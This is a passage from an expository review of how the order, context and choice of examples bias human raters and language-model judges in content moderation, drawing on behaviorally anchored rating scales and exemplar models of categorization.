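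Rare targets can also have the opposite effect. In visual search, according to Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), people usually become less willing to call an ambiguous item a target when targets are rare, and they miss more of them. According to *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (2025), Lyu and colleagues showed that the direction can depend on whether people are told after each judgment if they were right. A moderation team therefore can't tell from the rarity of violations alone whether its raters will become stricter or more lenient, because feedback on their judgments also matters.

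### The previous item in crowdsourced labelling

Ordinary labelling work also shows effects in both directions. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, reanalysed existing datasets to see whether workers' labels depended on the label they had given just before. For numerical ratings they fitted the equation

label = β₀ + β₁ × previous label + β₂ × correct label

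and for tasks with two possible answers they used the logistic version. If workers judge every item on its own, β₁ is zero.

In both two-answer tasks, workers with at least 60% accuracy were less likely to repeat the answer they had just given. The odds of repeating it fell by about 16% (β₁ = −0.17) when they had to say whether one sentence followed from another, and by about 43% (β₁ = −0.57) when they had to say which of two events came first. This could be contrast, but it could also be the gambler's fallacy, in which workers expect the answers to alternate, even if the item itself looks no different to them.

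When workers rated translations on a 100-point slider, β₁ was positive, so each score moved towards the previous one. It was 0.03 for reliable workers and 0.19 for those who had failed the quality checks. Among reliable workers, it fell over a batch of 100 items, from 0.044 in the first third to 0.015 in the last, perhaps because they were still working out how to use the scale at the start.

The response format may explain why the tasks gave conflicting results. A previous score gives workers a number to adjust from, as in anchoring, whereas two-answer tasks leave more room for the gambler's fallacy. But the tasks also differed in material and length, so this comparison can't show whether the format caused the conflict.

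When one worker scored each translation, translations that followed a good one scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than those that followed a bad one. Averaging over 15 workers reduced the gap only to 0.12, because all of them saw the translations in the same order. Mathur and colleagues recommend giving each worker a separate random order, so that the bias averages out. Guideline examples pose a similar problem, because if every rater reads the same ones, a majority vote will not cancel their influence.

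### Three reviews at the start

Of these studies, *Intelligent Calibration for Bias Reduction in Sentiment Corpora Annotation Process* (Toker, Sarne and Schler, 2024) comes closest to choosing examples deliberately. Across 17 treatments, 1,640 annotators from two crowdsourcing platforms rated the sentiment of food or hotel reviews from 1 (strongly negative) to 5 (strongly positive). Each annotator took part in only one treatment and could not go back to change a score.

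In some treatments, Toker and colleagues put the most positive or the most negative food reviews first. Annotators who began with positive reviews gave lower scores overall, and those who began with negative reviews gave higher ones. Toker and colleagues call this anchoring, but it is a contrast effect, because the scores moved away from the first reviews. Average scores were almost identical on the two platforms, so the result does not seem to depend on one pool of workers.

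They then looked for opening reviews that would reduce the error. As the correct score for a review they took the average from a separate group, whose members had each seen the reviews in a random order. The error was the mean absolute difference between an annotator's scores and these averages. A statistical model, trained to predict from the opening three reviews whether an annotator's error would be high or low, led to these rules:

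- The opening review should be neither among the most negative fifth nor among the most positive fifth.
- A very negative review should follow it.
- The last of the three should have a correct score of about 3.
- People should largely agree on the scores of the last two.

The model was only 61% accurate, but the rules worked. Annotators rated three calibration reviews and then 15 others, and only the last 15 counted towards the error.

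| Reviews | Chosen calibration set | Random set | No calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food, main set | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Food, other set | 0.34 | – | 0.44 |
| Hotels | 0.16 | – | 0.21 |

These figures appear to exclude the error that even a perfect annotator would make by rounding to whole numbers. For the hotel reviews, that rounding error is 0.25, which is larger than either error listed for them.

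In the main set, calibrating on any three reviews reduced the error by 0.04, and choosing them well reduced it by a further 0.07, so selection helped more than practice. The advantage was largest over the first five reviews that counted, where the error was 0.46 with the chosen set and 0.61 without calibration. The hotel result is also encouraging, because the researchers had derived the rules from food reviews only.

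Annotators rated the calibration reviews themselves and never saw the correct scores, so the experiment shows that the choice of opening cases matters even without correct answers attached. A guideline example adds a label, which could counteract the contrast by showing where the case belongs on the scale, or draw more attention to an extreme case. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities. Annotators also judged sentiment, where the crowd's average is treated as the correct answer, rather than compliance with a rule.

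### Earlier verdicts in a judge's conversation

To save money, developers often have a language model judge many items in one conversation, so the model sees its earlier verdicts when it judges the next item. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested how those verdicts affect later ones. Twelve models, from small open ones to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, answered yes-or-no questions about whether code was ready for use, a forum comment was appropriate or a meal was healthy. Each of the 63 test items appeared either alone or after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier questions with answers. The earlier answers were all accurate, and they were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly split. The analysis covers 84,088 model calls.

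Temkit's bias score measures movement towards "no" after mostly negative and balanced histories, but movement towards "yes" after mostly positive ones. Converted to a single direction, the average results are:

| Earlier answers | Change in the share of "yes", compared with no history |
|---|---|
| Mostly "no" | +11 points |
| Evenly split | +10 points |
| Mostly "yes" | +5 points |

Every kind of history made the models more likely to say "yes". The paper's abstract describes a pull towards "no", which does not fit its own formula or the results of the code task, where two of the models assigned a higher probability to "yes" after both positive and negative histories. In the moderation task, GPT-4.1 Nano rejected the comment "This is the dumbest idea I've ever heard. Who approved this?" ten times out of ten when it stood alone, but accepted it ten times out of ten after ten earlier questions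 with mostly "no" answers.

Whether this counts as assimilation or contrast depends on the comparison. Compared with no history, a history of mostly "yes" answers produced assimilation, and one of mostly "no" answers produced contrast. Comparing the two histories with each other shows contrast, since the models' rate of "yes" answers was about 6 points higher after mostly "no" answers. Range-frequency theory would predict this order, because a borderline comment ranks above more of its neighbours when most of them are terrible. Temkit did not test that explanation.

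The result also differs from Kapetanovic and colleagues' finding that judges mostly gave lower scores after seeing a low prior score. That prior score was for the same answer, so a judge could treat it as evidence about the answer. A verdict on someone else's comment doesn't provide such evidence and is easier to use as a standard of comparison.

History changed the most frequent answer in 15% of all combinations of model, item and condition, and in about 11% of those in content moderation. The average shift in moderation is uncertain because the estimate rests on 21 test comments and its confidence interval just includes zero. Across all tasks, the effect was more than twice as large for borderline cases, where the model had been most uncertain without a history (0.36 against 0.15 standard deviations).

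Five earlier questions had about the same effect as fifty. In another test, with two models on the code task, the position of the mostly negative answers in a long conversation made no difference. The length of the conversation explains only part of the effect. When Temkit replaced 50 evenly split judgments with 50 general-knowledge questions, "yes" answers rose by 5 points instead of 30 for GPT-4.1 Nano, and by 18 instead of 45 for Llama 3.2 3B. Temkit recommends starting a new conversation for each item.

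### Other comments in the same prompt

Developers can also put many items into one prompt and ask for all the verdicts at once. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) had five open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters judge 2,000 social media comments for harm, in random batches of 25. When they shuffled the comments into new batches and repeated the judgments, 13% to 16% of the decisions changed, depending on the model. Trivial changes, such as rewording the instruction or renaming the labels that identify the comments, altered at most 4% to 7%. In four larger models, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, 8% to 15% of the harm decisions changed with the batch.

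Judging comments in batches instead of singly reduced Gemma-4's flag rate from 49% to 31% and Granite's from 59% to 43%, but left GLM-4's at 48% and raised Qwen3-4B's from 58% to 60%. Three of the four larger models flagged fewer comments in batches, by 9 to 17 points. Because the researchers formed the batches at random, these figures show the average effect of judging a comment alongside others, not how the effect depends on whether the others are severe or mild. For a test of how the quality of surrounding items matters, Xie and Alanwar cite Chen and colleagues (2024), who placed relevant or irrelevant documents before fixed ones and found a contrast effect in a model's relevance judgments.

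Standard accuracy checks hardly register these changes. On harm and on a second task, grading short student answers, batching changed the five smaller models' ability to rank items correctly by at most 0.033 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Xie and Alanwar explain this with a version of the threshold model. Let *D* be the share of the variation in perceived severity that comes from the batch. If the threshold is at the median, two random batches lead to different decisions with probability

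arccos(1 − *D*) / π.

When *D* is 1%, 4.5% of decisions differ, and when *D* is 10%, 14.4% differ. A small influence on perceived severity is enough to change many decisions because many items lie near the threshold.

Just before a model gave its verdict on a chosen item, the researchers also edited its prompt and its answer so far. Replacing the earlier verdicts with those from another batch, while keeping the neighbours' texts, changed 7% to 23% of decisions on harm and grading. Replacing the texts and keeping the verdicts changed 9% to 26%. A guideline example also consists of a text and a verdict, so either part could plausibly shift a judge's verdict.

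Averaging helped only a little. The majority verdict from fifteen random batches still differed from the verdict on the item alone in 8% to 18% of cases. The effect was much weaker when the task was easy. When the models sorted reviews by whether they had at least four stars, a new batch changed only 3% to 4% of decisions.

### A toxic reply beside a toxic comment

Sometimes the neighbouring case is relevant, because a reply can be hard to understand without the comment it answers. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, had language models label about 1.25 million news comments. The models labelled each reply twice, once on its own and once with the comment it answered. The reference labels came from crowd workers who saw each comment on its own.

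When Claude Haiku 5.5 could see the parent comment, it flagged 73% of the toxic replies to civil comments but only 69% of the toxic replies to toxic ones. Qwen2.5-7B flagged 27% and 17%. When Haiku saw the replies alone, it flagged 65% of those to civil comments and 68% of those to toxic ones, so the lower rate for replies to toxic comments does not arise because those replies are harder to recognize. Yue and Vance describe it as a contrast effect, in which a toxic reply looks less toxic next to a toxic parent comment.

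Human raters seem to react to the parent comment differently than Haiku does. For 9,903 of the replies, there are also labels from people who saw the parent. In this subset, Yue and Vance found that raters who saw only the reply labeled it toxic 2.48 times as often when the parent was toxic as when it was civil. For raters who saw both comments, the ratio was 3.36. Haiku's ratio for the same replies fell from 1.46 to 1.24 when it saw the parent.

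The inclusion/exclusion model may explain the difference. People may read the two comments as parts of one quarrel, so a hostile parent makes a hostile reading of the reply more plausible, while the models may compare the reply with the parent. But the raters who saw the parent were less strict overall, calling 1.2% of the replies toxic, compared with 7.2% among the original raters. Their higher ratio means only that a larger share of their few flags went to replies to toxic comments.

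## Behaviorally anchored rating scales

Since the 1960s, employers have tried to make raters more consistent by placing short examples of real conduct at several points along a rating scale. Psychologists call the result a behaviorally anchored rating scale, or BARS. The examples are called anchors, but they have little to do with the anchoring effect, in which the first number people see pulls their later judgments toward it. Researchers have compared scales with and without such examples, and in a few experiments they changed the examples themselves.

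### The trouble with numbers and adjectives

On early appraisal forms, supervisors rated an employee's leadership or integrity by marking a line, often with only numbers or adjectives as a guide. According to the National Research Council's *Pay for Performance* (1991), decades of research found these ratings unreliable. Supervisors also tended to rate people higher than their work deserved, which psychologists call leniency, and to give everybody much the same rating. Another common error, halo, is rating one employee about equally on planning, leadership and quality of work, although these ought to be separate dimensions.

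Many scholars blamed the lack of guidance. Finley (1975), in *The Effects of Scale Continuity and Behavioral Anchor Specificity*, describes an experiment by Ghiselli in which people ranked fourteen adjectives for job success from best to worst. "Satisfactory" came anywhere from fifth to eleventh. Two supervisors who both tick "satisfactory" may therefore mean different things, and an example of what a satisfactory employee does should bring their meanings closer together. In the threshold model, each step on a scale has its own threshold, and the hope was that examples would give all raters the same thresholds.

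### Building a scale

The psychologists Patricia Smith and Lorne Kendall published the standard procedure in 1963. It has five steps:

1. People who know the job describe critical incidents, which are specific things an employee did that were especially effective or ineffective.
2. The developers sort the incidents into dimensions, such as customer relations, and write a definition of each dimension.
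3. A second group receives the definitions and the incidents and assigns each incident to the dimension it seems to fit best. This is called retranslation, because it resembles translating a text back into the original language to check the translation.
4. Judges rate how good or bad the conduct in each incident is, often from 1 to 7. The mean rating gives the incident its place on the scale.
5. The developers keep only the incidents on which the judges agree, both about the dimension and about the rating.

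Finley used this procedure to build scales for the managers of a chain of stores. Interviews with their supervisors produced 18 dimensions with at least three incidents each. The supervisors then sorted and rated the incidents. Finley kept an incident if at least 80% of the supervisors put it in the same dimension and the standard deviation of their ratings was comparatively small. Finley dropped seven of the 18 dimensions because the supervisors could not sort the incidents reliably or the remaining incidents did not cover enough of the scale.

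Even the incidents that passed were rated less consistently than their positions on the form suggest. For work effort, the high example had a mean rating of 5.59 and the middle example 4.72, a difference of 0.87 points, but the standard deviation of the judges' ratings was more than 1 for each. Some judges probably rated the middle example as highly as others rated the high one.

The video site could build a scale for humiliating comments in the same way. Suppose it also has rules against threats and against exposing private facts. Twenty moderators assign each of six comments to one of the three rules and rate its severity from 0 to 10. The site keeps a comment in the scale if at least 80% of the moderators assign it to the humiliation rule and the standard deviation of its severity ratings is at most 1.5. The severities below come from the earlier table, and the other numbers are invented.

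| Comment | Assigned to humiliation | Typical severity | Standard deviation | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A little flat in the second verse." | 85% | 2 | 0.9 | keep |
| "The worst singing I have ever heard, every single note." | 90% | 5.5 | 1.2 | keep |
| "Whoever told you that you could sing owes you an apology." | 95% | 6.2 | 2.3 | drop |
| A joke about the singer's weight | 100% | 7 | 1.0 | keep |
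| A comment that laughs at the singer's divorce and tags the former wife | 60% | 9 | 0.8 | drop |
| A call to spread a clip of the singer crying | 95% | 10 | 0.7 | keep |

The divorce comment fails because many moderators think it belongs under private facts, and the apology comment fails because moderators disagree about how bad it is. The finished scale has anchors at 2, 5.5, 7 and 10, and a rater places each new comment among them. For instance, a jibe about the singer's teeth would go near the weight joke.

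The scale has no anchor between 5.5 and 7, although the site's line falls in that range and raters most need help there. Smith and Kendall's procedure will often produce such a gap, because judges tend to disagree about the cases that a rule leaves open. The procedure gives raters a shared idea of the whole scale, but it is a poor way to find boundary examples.

### Comparisons with plainer formats

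The most informative comparisons keep the dimensions the same and remove only the examples. Borman and Dunnette (1975), in *Behavior-Based Versus Trait-Oriented Performance Ratings*, had 23 US Navy officers rate their subordinates on anchored scales, on scales with the same dimensions and definitions but no examples, and on scales for personal traits. The anchored scales did somewhat better than the other two on three of four measures. Burnaska and Hollmann (1974), in *An empirical comparison of the relative effects of rater response biases*, also compared scales with and without examples, along with a third set whose dimensions the researchers chose themselves. They found leniency and halo in all three formats.

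In a larger study described by the National Research Council, Campbell and colleagues (1973) collected ratings of 537 department store managers. The anchored scales produced less halo and less leniency than a method in which raters said how often a manager showed each kind of behaviour. But both methods used the same dimensions, and the raters had helped to develop them, so the study compared two ways of presenting much the same material. Developing the anchored scales also took a great deal of work, although the managers felt that it had taught them which behaviours mattered.

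Examples seem to help most with agreement between raters. In *Effects of Behavioral Anchors on Peer Evaluation Reliability*, Ohland, Layton and colleagues (2005) studied engineering students who rated their classmates over four years of courses. Adding behavioural examples to a single-question form significantly improved agreement.

An anchored scale can lose some of its advantages when used in a new workplace. Borman and Vallon (1974), in *A View of What Can Happen When Behavioral Expectation Scales are Developed*, compared an anchored scale developed elsewhere with a simple numerical one. Raters agreed slightly more on the anchored scale and felt more confident, but they were also more lenient and distinguished less well between employees. Borman and Vallon suggest two explanations: the raters had not helped build the scale, and some of the examples did not suit the new setting. A platform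 that borrows another platform's guideline examples might have both problems.

In 1980 Landy and Farr reviewed hundreds of articles on performance rating from the previous three decades. They found no clear evidence that any one format was better than the others, and they called for a moratorium on research into formats. Cambon and Steiner (2015) write in *When Rating Format Induces Different Rating Processes* that researchers have largely respected the moratorium. The National Research Council also reported a consensus that the format makes very little difference, as long as the dimensions and scale anchors are clearly defined.

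This consensus is less well supported than it sounds. The Council notes that some of the studies behind it used the BARS procedure to develop the dimensions for every format they compared, so even the plain scales benefited from careful job analysis. The raters were often unrepresentative too. *Behavioral expectation scales versus nonanchored and trait rating systems*, a study of sales staff, observes that many of the comparisons had students rate their teachers, and that only a few sound ones involved managers and their subordinates.

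The measures are also a problem. Saal, Downey and Lahey (1980), in *Rating the Ratings*, reviewed more than 20 articles and found that researchers defined and calculated rating errors inconsistently. High ratings are not always errors either, since, as Finley points out, a team may have lost its weakest members over the years and deserve its good scores. Raters may also agree only because they share a bias. To find out whether examples make ratings more accurate, researchers need to know the correct ratings, which nobody knows in an ordinary workplace.

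Laboratory studies can get around this. In an experiment by Borman (1978), described by the National Research Council, raters watched videotaped scenes of managers and recruiters at work, and a panel of experts supplied the correct ratings. On anchored scales, the raters' scores correlated with the experts' at 0.69 for managers and 0.64 for recruiters. So people can use these scales fairly well under good conditions. But a high correlation doesn't rule out a shift in where raters draw the line, because it would be just as high if every rater had scored everyone a point too low.

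### Milder and more extreme examples

Most format comparisons test whether having examples helps. Barnes-Farrell and Weiss (1983), in *Effects of Standard Extremity on Mixed Standard Scale Performance Ratings*, tested whether the choice of examples matters. They used a relative of BARS called the mixed standard scale, which has a high, a middle and a low example for each dimension. The rater sees the examples in random order, without their levels, and decides whether the person is better than, equal to or worse than each one. A formula converts the three answers into a rating from 1 to 7, with a 7 for someone who is better than all three examples.

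The formula does not account for how extreme the examples are. Barnes-Farrell and Weiss therefore expected extreme examples to push ratings towards the middle, since few people surpass an outstanding example or fall below a terrible one. They made three versions of a form for rating teachers, with very extreme, moderately extreme and mild examples. Each of 248 students received one version at random and used it to rate their psychology instructor.

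On all four dimensions, the average rating was closest to the middle of the scale when the examples were most extreme. The effect of the examples was clear for two dimensions (the instructor's knowledge and ability to motivate students) and borderline for the other two. The choice of examples also seemed to change how the instructors ranked, although there were only seven instructors.

This shift can happen even if the students' impressions of an instructor stay the same. Suppose the video site gives its top score to every comment that a rater finds worse than the highest example. As before, perceived severity among reported comments has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2. If the highest example is the weight joke, at 7, then 6.7% of comments get the top score. If it is the divorce comment, at 9, only 0.6% do, even though the raters' impressions are the same. A guideline to remove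 "anything worse than these examples" has the same weakness, because the examples set the threshold.

### Examples that were true but not typical

An example can also mislead when it describes something that really happened. In *Behavioral Anchors as a Source of Bias in Rating*, Murphy and Constans (1987) had 180 participants watch and rate videotaped lectures. The scales contained examples of either good or bad performance that had occurred on the tapes but were not representative of how the lecturer performed overall. Half of the participants read the scales before watching, and half only afterwards.

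The ratings moved towards the examples on the scale. A lecturer might explain most things clearly but lose track of the argument once. If the scale gives losing track of the argument as an example of poor teaching, this lecturer will tend to get a lower rating than if the example describes one of the lecture's best moments. The correct rating is the same in both cases, so the difference is a bias.

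Murphy and Constans varied the reading order to find out when the bias arises. A participant who has already read about losing the thread might watch for it during the lecture and pay less attention to the clear explanations around it. Someone who reads the scale only after the lecture can be biased by it only while remembering the lecture or choosing a rating. If the examples had also directed attention during the lecture, the bias should have been larger among those who read the scale first, but its size did not differ significantly between the two groups. Murphy and Constans concluded that examples may bias what raters recall but probably do not bias what they observe.

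Other research makes it plausible that recall is the weak point. Murphy, Martin and Garcia (1982), in *Do behavioral observation scales measure observation?*, draw on memory studies suggesting that people's general judgments of a person shape what they recall of that person's behaviour. The National Research Council similarly suggests that supervisors may remember a general impression of an employee and reconstruct the details from it when a form asks for them. An example on the form could then remind a supervisor of one particular event, which would count for more than all the events the form does not mention.

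The timing result supports an effect after observation more strongly than it rules out an effect on observation itself. If each of the four groups had 45 participants who each gave one rating, the difference between the two biases would have had to be about 0.8 standard deviations for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The experiment could easily have missed a modest effect on attention.

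The result also doesn't show whether the examples affect recall or bias ratings through a simpler process. A participant may remember the whole lecture well, see a description of something the lecturer did, and choose the rating printed next to it. The example would then distort the final judgment but not the memory. Both processes would produce the same bias whether people read the scale before or after the lecture.

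### Does the bias matter in practice?

Murphy and Pardaffy (1989), in *Bias in Behaviorally Anchored Rating Scales*, tested whether the bias spreads to other dimensions. In two studies, they changed the examples on one of the 1987 scales and looked at ratings on other dimensions, some more closely related to the changed one than others. They found no spread in either study and concluded that this kind of bias will not substantially affect performance ratings in organizations.

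Piotrowski, Barnes-Farrell and Esrig (1989) replicated and extended the original experiment in *Behaviorally Anchored Bias*. Cambon and Steiner cite the study as evidence that formats influence both what raters observe and what they recall. But they also cite Murphy and Constans for both effects, so the citation is little help in determining whether the bias arises during observation or recall.

Whether a bias on one scale matters depends on how an organization uses the ratings. If a company averages eight dimensions, a one-point error on one of them changes the average by an eighth of a point. But Murphy and Pardaffy changed the examples on a single scale. If misleading examples shifted ratings on all eight scales by one point in the same direction, the average would move by a full point, even if the bias on each scale didn't affect the others.

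A better reason to expect small effects at work is that the laboratory scales described events from the tape that people had just watched. A supervisor who has known an employee for a year will seldom find one of the employee's own actions printed on the form. The experiments show that unrepresentative examples can bias ratings when they closely match the case, but they do not show how often such matches occur. With most appraisal forms, they probably don't occur very often.

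### From lectures to comments

A content rater usually has the comment on screen while choosing a label, so biased recall should matter much less than it did for the lectures. But a rater who judges a two-hour livestream, or decides whether an account's history amounts to harassment, has to sum up many events from memory, as the participants did. If the guideline describes one cruel remark and the streamer made a similar one, that remark may outweigh the rest of the stream in the rater's judgment.

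Matching an item to an example is a greater worry for short comments. The BARS experiments did not test it separately, but it doesn't depend on memory, so it could happen even while the rater is looking at the comment. Suppose a guideline lists the comment about the singer's divorce as a violation. A rater then sees "You can hear the divorce in every line, and it's the best thing you've written." Both comments mention the divorce, but only the one in the guideline ridicules it. A hurried rater might notice the shared topic and flag the compliment. If examples affect raters this way, having them study the comment before opening the guideline won't help, since the participants who watched the lecture first showed the bias too.

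Close matches may also be more common in moderation than in staff appraisal. The same insults and jokes recur thousands of times on a platform, and guideline writers tend to choose examples from what raters see.

Murphy and Pardaffy's reassurance is less useful here because a platform often makes one decision under one rule, with no other dimensions to reduce the effect of an error. If a misleading example shifts the ratings for humiliation, the humiliation rating alone can determine whether a comment is removed, even if the ratings for threats stay the same.

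## How people learn a category from examples

A rater who flags a compliment because it shares a topic with a guideline example is judging by resemblance instead of by the rule. Psychologists study such judgments as part of categorization, which is how people decide that a thing belongs to a group such as birds or threats. Their models predict numerically how far an example should move a threshold, and their experiments test which sets of training examples teach a category best.

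### Averages, remembered cases and rules

Suppose a new moderator has read four humiliating comments and four acceptable ones, all labelled, and now has to judge a ninth.

According to prototype theories, the moderator averages the comments in each group into a prototype and picks the label whose prototype is closer to the new comment. In exemplar theories, the moderator remembers the individual comments, adds up how similar the new comment is to those under each label, and picks the label with the higher total. In rule-based theories, the moderator works out a condition, such as "it mocks the singer's body", and checks whether the new comment meets it. In some versions, people also memorize a few exceptions to their rule.

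Even with a written rule, raters may well fall back on the examples when they are unsure how to apply it. The video site's rule, for instance, contains the word "ridicules", and a rater may be unsure whether a comment ridicules anyone.

Behaviour alone rarely shows which theory is right. Nosofsky and Johansen show that many results credited to rules or prototypes also fit a single exemplar model, provided that similarity depends on the context. People attend to some features more than others, and they tell items apart more finely in some tasks than in others. This flexibility makes the exemplar model hard to refute, because it can make the same predictions as rule and prototype models.

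### The generalized context model

The best-known exemplar model is the generalized context model, which the psychologist Robert Nosofsky published in 1986. It assumes that similarity falls exponentially with distance. For an item at distance *d* from an example,

similarity = e^(−*c* × *d*),

where *c* is the rater's sensitivity. A rater with a high *c* treats even nearby items as quite different, so only the closest examples count. If the rater has no general preference for either label, the chance of a flag is

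P(flag) = summed similarity to the violating examples / summed similarity to all examples.

On the severity scale from 0 to 10, with *c* = 1, suppose an acceptable example is at 2 and a violating one is at 8. A new comment at 4.5 is 2.5 points from the acceptable example and 3.5 from the violating one. The similarities are e^(−2.5) = 0.082 and e^(−3.5) = 0.030, so the chance of a flag is 0.030 / 0.112, or 0.27.

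If the author replaces the violating example with one at 6, the comment at 4.5 is 1.5 points away. Their similarity is 0.223, and the chance of a flag rises to 0.223 / 0.305, or 0.73. With one example on each side, the model's threshold is halfway between them, so it drops from 5 to 4. This is assimilation, because comments near the new example now tend to receive its label.

Comments differ in more than severity. *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality* (Nosofsky, 1988) compares items on several features by adding up the distances, which amounts to multiplying the similarities. Two items are then very similar only if they are similar on every feature. The compliment that mentions the singer's divorce and the violating comment about the divorce share a topic, so their distance on that feature is 0. If they are 4 points apart in hostility,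 their similarity is 1 × e^(−4), or 0.02, and the example should hardly affect the verdict. If a hurried rater ignores hostility and looks only at topic, the similarity is 1, which is how this model explains the mistaken flag.

### A test with an extreme example

Adding a violating example at 10 to the original pair at 2 and 8 raises the chance of a flag only slightly, from 0.27 to 0.29, because the new example is 5.5 points from the comment at 4.5 and contributes a similarity of only 0.004. A contrast effect, as in range-frequency theory, would instead lower the chance of a flag. To test these predictions, an experimenter could give two groups of raters the same rule and the same pair of examples, add the extreme example for one group, and compare how often each group flags comments just below the line.

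This test has two weaknesses. First, the exemplar model predicts such a small rise that an experimenter would need about 4,800 independent judgments per group for an 80% chance of detecting it. Second, a fall would not prove contrast, because a prototype theory predicts one too. The extreme example moves the average of the violating examples from 8 to 9, further from the comment, so the predicted chance of a flag drops to 0.12 when similarity is calculated in the same way.

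A different change, replacing the violating example at 8 with two examples at 6 and 10, distinguishes all three accounts. The average of the violating examples is still 8, and the acceptable example stays at 2. The table gives each account's prediction for the comment at 4.5.

| Violating examples | Exemplar model | Prototype model | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.27 | 0.27 | starting point |
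| 6 | 0.73 | 0.73 | more flags |
| 8 and 10 | 0.29 | 0.12 | fewer flags |
| 6 and 10 | 0.73 | 0.27 | fewer flags |

The last row is the most useful because the predictions are far apart. An experimenter would learn very little from the first two rows, since every account predicts more flags when the only violating example becomes milder. Someone who follows a rule and uses the examples only to locate the line should ignore the example at 10, because the milder example already rules out every position for the line that the example at 10 does.

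Real raters may do several of these things at once, and the effects could partly cancel out. Mittal and colleagues ran an experiment on language model judges that is relevant to the same question.

### Explained solutions and side-by-side comparison

In these models, an example is a point with a label. Guideline examples often include the reasoning as well, and research on teaching suggests that this helps beginners. In 1985 the psychologists John Sweller and Graham Cooper had some students study solved algebra problems while others solved the same kind of problem themselves. Those who studied solutions needed less time to learn, and later solved similar problems faster and with fewer errors. Psychologists call this the worked-example effect. The usual explanation is that beginners who search for a solution have little attention left to learn the method.

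The benefit applied only to problems with the same structure as the examples. A moderator who has read why the joke about the singer's weight must be removed may therefore be better at judging a joke about teeth, but no better at judging the apology comment.

Kalyuga and colleagues (2001) found that inexperienced trade apprentices learned more from worked examples than from solving problems, but that this advantage disappeared and eventually reversed as they gained experience. People who already have a method must spend effort reconciling it with an explanation they don't need. Experienced moderators might similarly gain little from a long explanation of an obvious case. However, these studies measured how well people solved problems, and do not show whether explaining an example makes it shift a threshold more or less.

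People also learn categories better when they see cases with different labels close together. In studies by Kornell and Bjork (2008), people learned to recognize painters' styles better when the paintings of several artists were mixed than when they saw one artist's work at a time. Kang and Pashler (2012) found that showing works by different artists side by side had the same benefit, but spacing out one artist's paintings did not. This is probably because people notice what distinguishes two artists only when they can compare them. Such comparisons are easier with a contrast pair, such as "your singing is a joke" and "your face is a joke", than in a guideline that lists all its violations and then all its acceptable cases.

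### Training without ambiguous cases

These findings seem to favour boundary examples, since people learn most from comparing two cases that are nearly alike. Research on idealized training sets supports the opposite conclusion. In these sets, the teacher leaves out or plays down ambiguous cases, so the examples are clearer than the cases people will meet later.

Giguère and Love (2013) argue that people decide by recalling a few similar cases and that chance affects which ones come to mind. More training can't remove this source of error, but clearer examples can reduce it. In their experiments, people classified new items more accurately after training on an idealized set of examples than on a realistic one. In the idealized set, members of each category were more alike and farther from the boundary between categories, and the more likely label was always given as the correct answer. The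 security writer Schneier (2013) notes in *Training Baggage Screeners* that the research could apply to airport staff who check luggage.

The generalized context model shows why clear examples might help. Imagine a rater who has no rule and has seen just two labelled comments, either a clear pair at 2 and 10 or a boundary pair at 5.5 and 7. With *c* = 1, the rater flags new comments this often:

| Severity of the new comment | Clear pair | Boundary pair |
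|---|---|---|
| 2 | under 1% | 18% |
| 5.5 | 27% | 18% |
| 7 | 88% | 82% |
| 9 | over 99% | 82% |

With the boundary pair, the rater does better on the comment at 5.5 but much worse on the comment at 2, which nobody should flag. The rater also fails to flag almost a fifth of comments at 9. The two examples are only 1.5 points apart, so a very severe comment is not much closer to one than to the other, and the rater easily recalls the wrong one.

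This problem shrinks when raters recall more cases. If each recalled case has an 82% chance of being the violating example, a rater who follows the majority of three recalled cases flags the comment at 9 about 91% of the time. With fifteen cases, the rate rises to over 99%. Boundary examples therefore mainly handicap people who decide from very few memories.

Patil, Zhu and colleagues, in *Optimal Teaching for Limited-Capacity Human Learners* (2014), tested this with 600 people recruited online, who learned to sort lines into two categories by length. The correct label was a matter of chance, but longer lines were more likely to belong to one category and shorter lines to the other. Each person practised on 20 lines, with feedback after every answer, and then sorted 60 lines from the whole range without feedback. Patil and colleagues used four kinds of practice set:

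- Clear sets had all their lines far from the boundary.
- Spread sets had lines at even intervals from the boundary outwards.
- Near-boundary sets had all their lines close to the boundary, on both sides.
- Random sets had random lengths and labels that were sometimes misleading.

The researchers also calculated the error of two versions of the generalized context model. One had limited memory and used settings fitted to people's answers in Giguère and Love's second experiment. The other behaved as if it could retrieve nearly all its stored examples. No learner can get below an error of 0.216 on this task, because the labels are partly random.

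| Practice set | Error with limited memory | Error with ample memory |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.245 | 0.216 |
| Spread | 0.261 | 0.216 |
| Near-boundary | 0.397 | 0.216 |
| Random | 0.332 (average) | 0.262 (average) |

People's results followed the pattern in the limited-memory column. The clear and spread groups did best, with no significant difference between them. The near-boundary group did worst, even worse than the random group, and scored roughly half a standard deviation below the clear group. Participants presumably had trouble remembering which length was which when a line appeared alone, rather than trouble seeing the difference, since 97% could say which of two near-boundary lines was longer when they saw them together.

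The comparison between the random and clear sets is harder to interpret because the random sets differed in their lengths and also had misleading labels. The comparison between the clear and near-boundary sets doesn't have this problem. Encouragingly, the spread sets, which also contained difficult cases, worked about as well as the clear ones.

In *Improved classification of mammograms following idealized training*, Hornsby and Love (2014) found a similar advantage with breast X-rays, a task much closer to real decisions than classifying lines. Participants learned to classify the X-rays as normal or tumorous, either from images that an earlier group had found relatively unambiguous or from a representative range. Those who trained only on the easy images were more accurate on a test that included all kinds, but they had difficulty with test images very unlike the ones they had trained on.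 A moderator who has seen only blatant abuse may have the same difficulty with abuse phrased as a sarcastic compliment.

### When boundary examples teach well

In theory, a teacher who knows where to draw the line between two categories needs only two examples, one just on each side of it. A student who trusts the labels can't misplace the line by more than the gap between the examples. Khan, Zhu and Mutlu, in *How Do Humans Teach* (2011), point out that this method conflicts with curriculum learning, which starts with easy cases and moves on to hard ones. When they asked people to teach a robot a threshold, participants used three strategies, one of which followed the curriculum principle.

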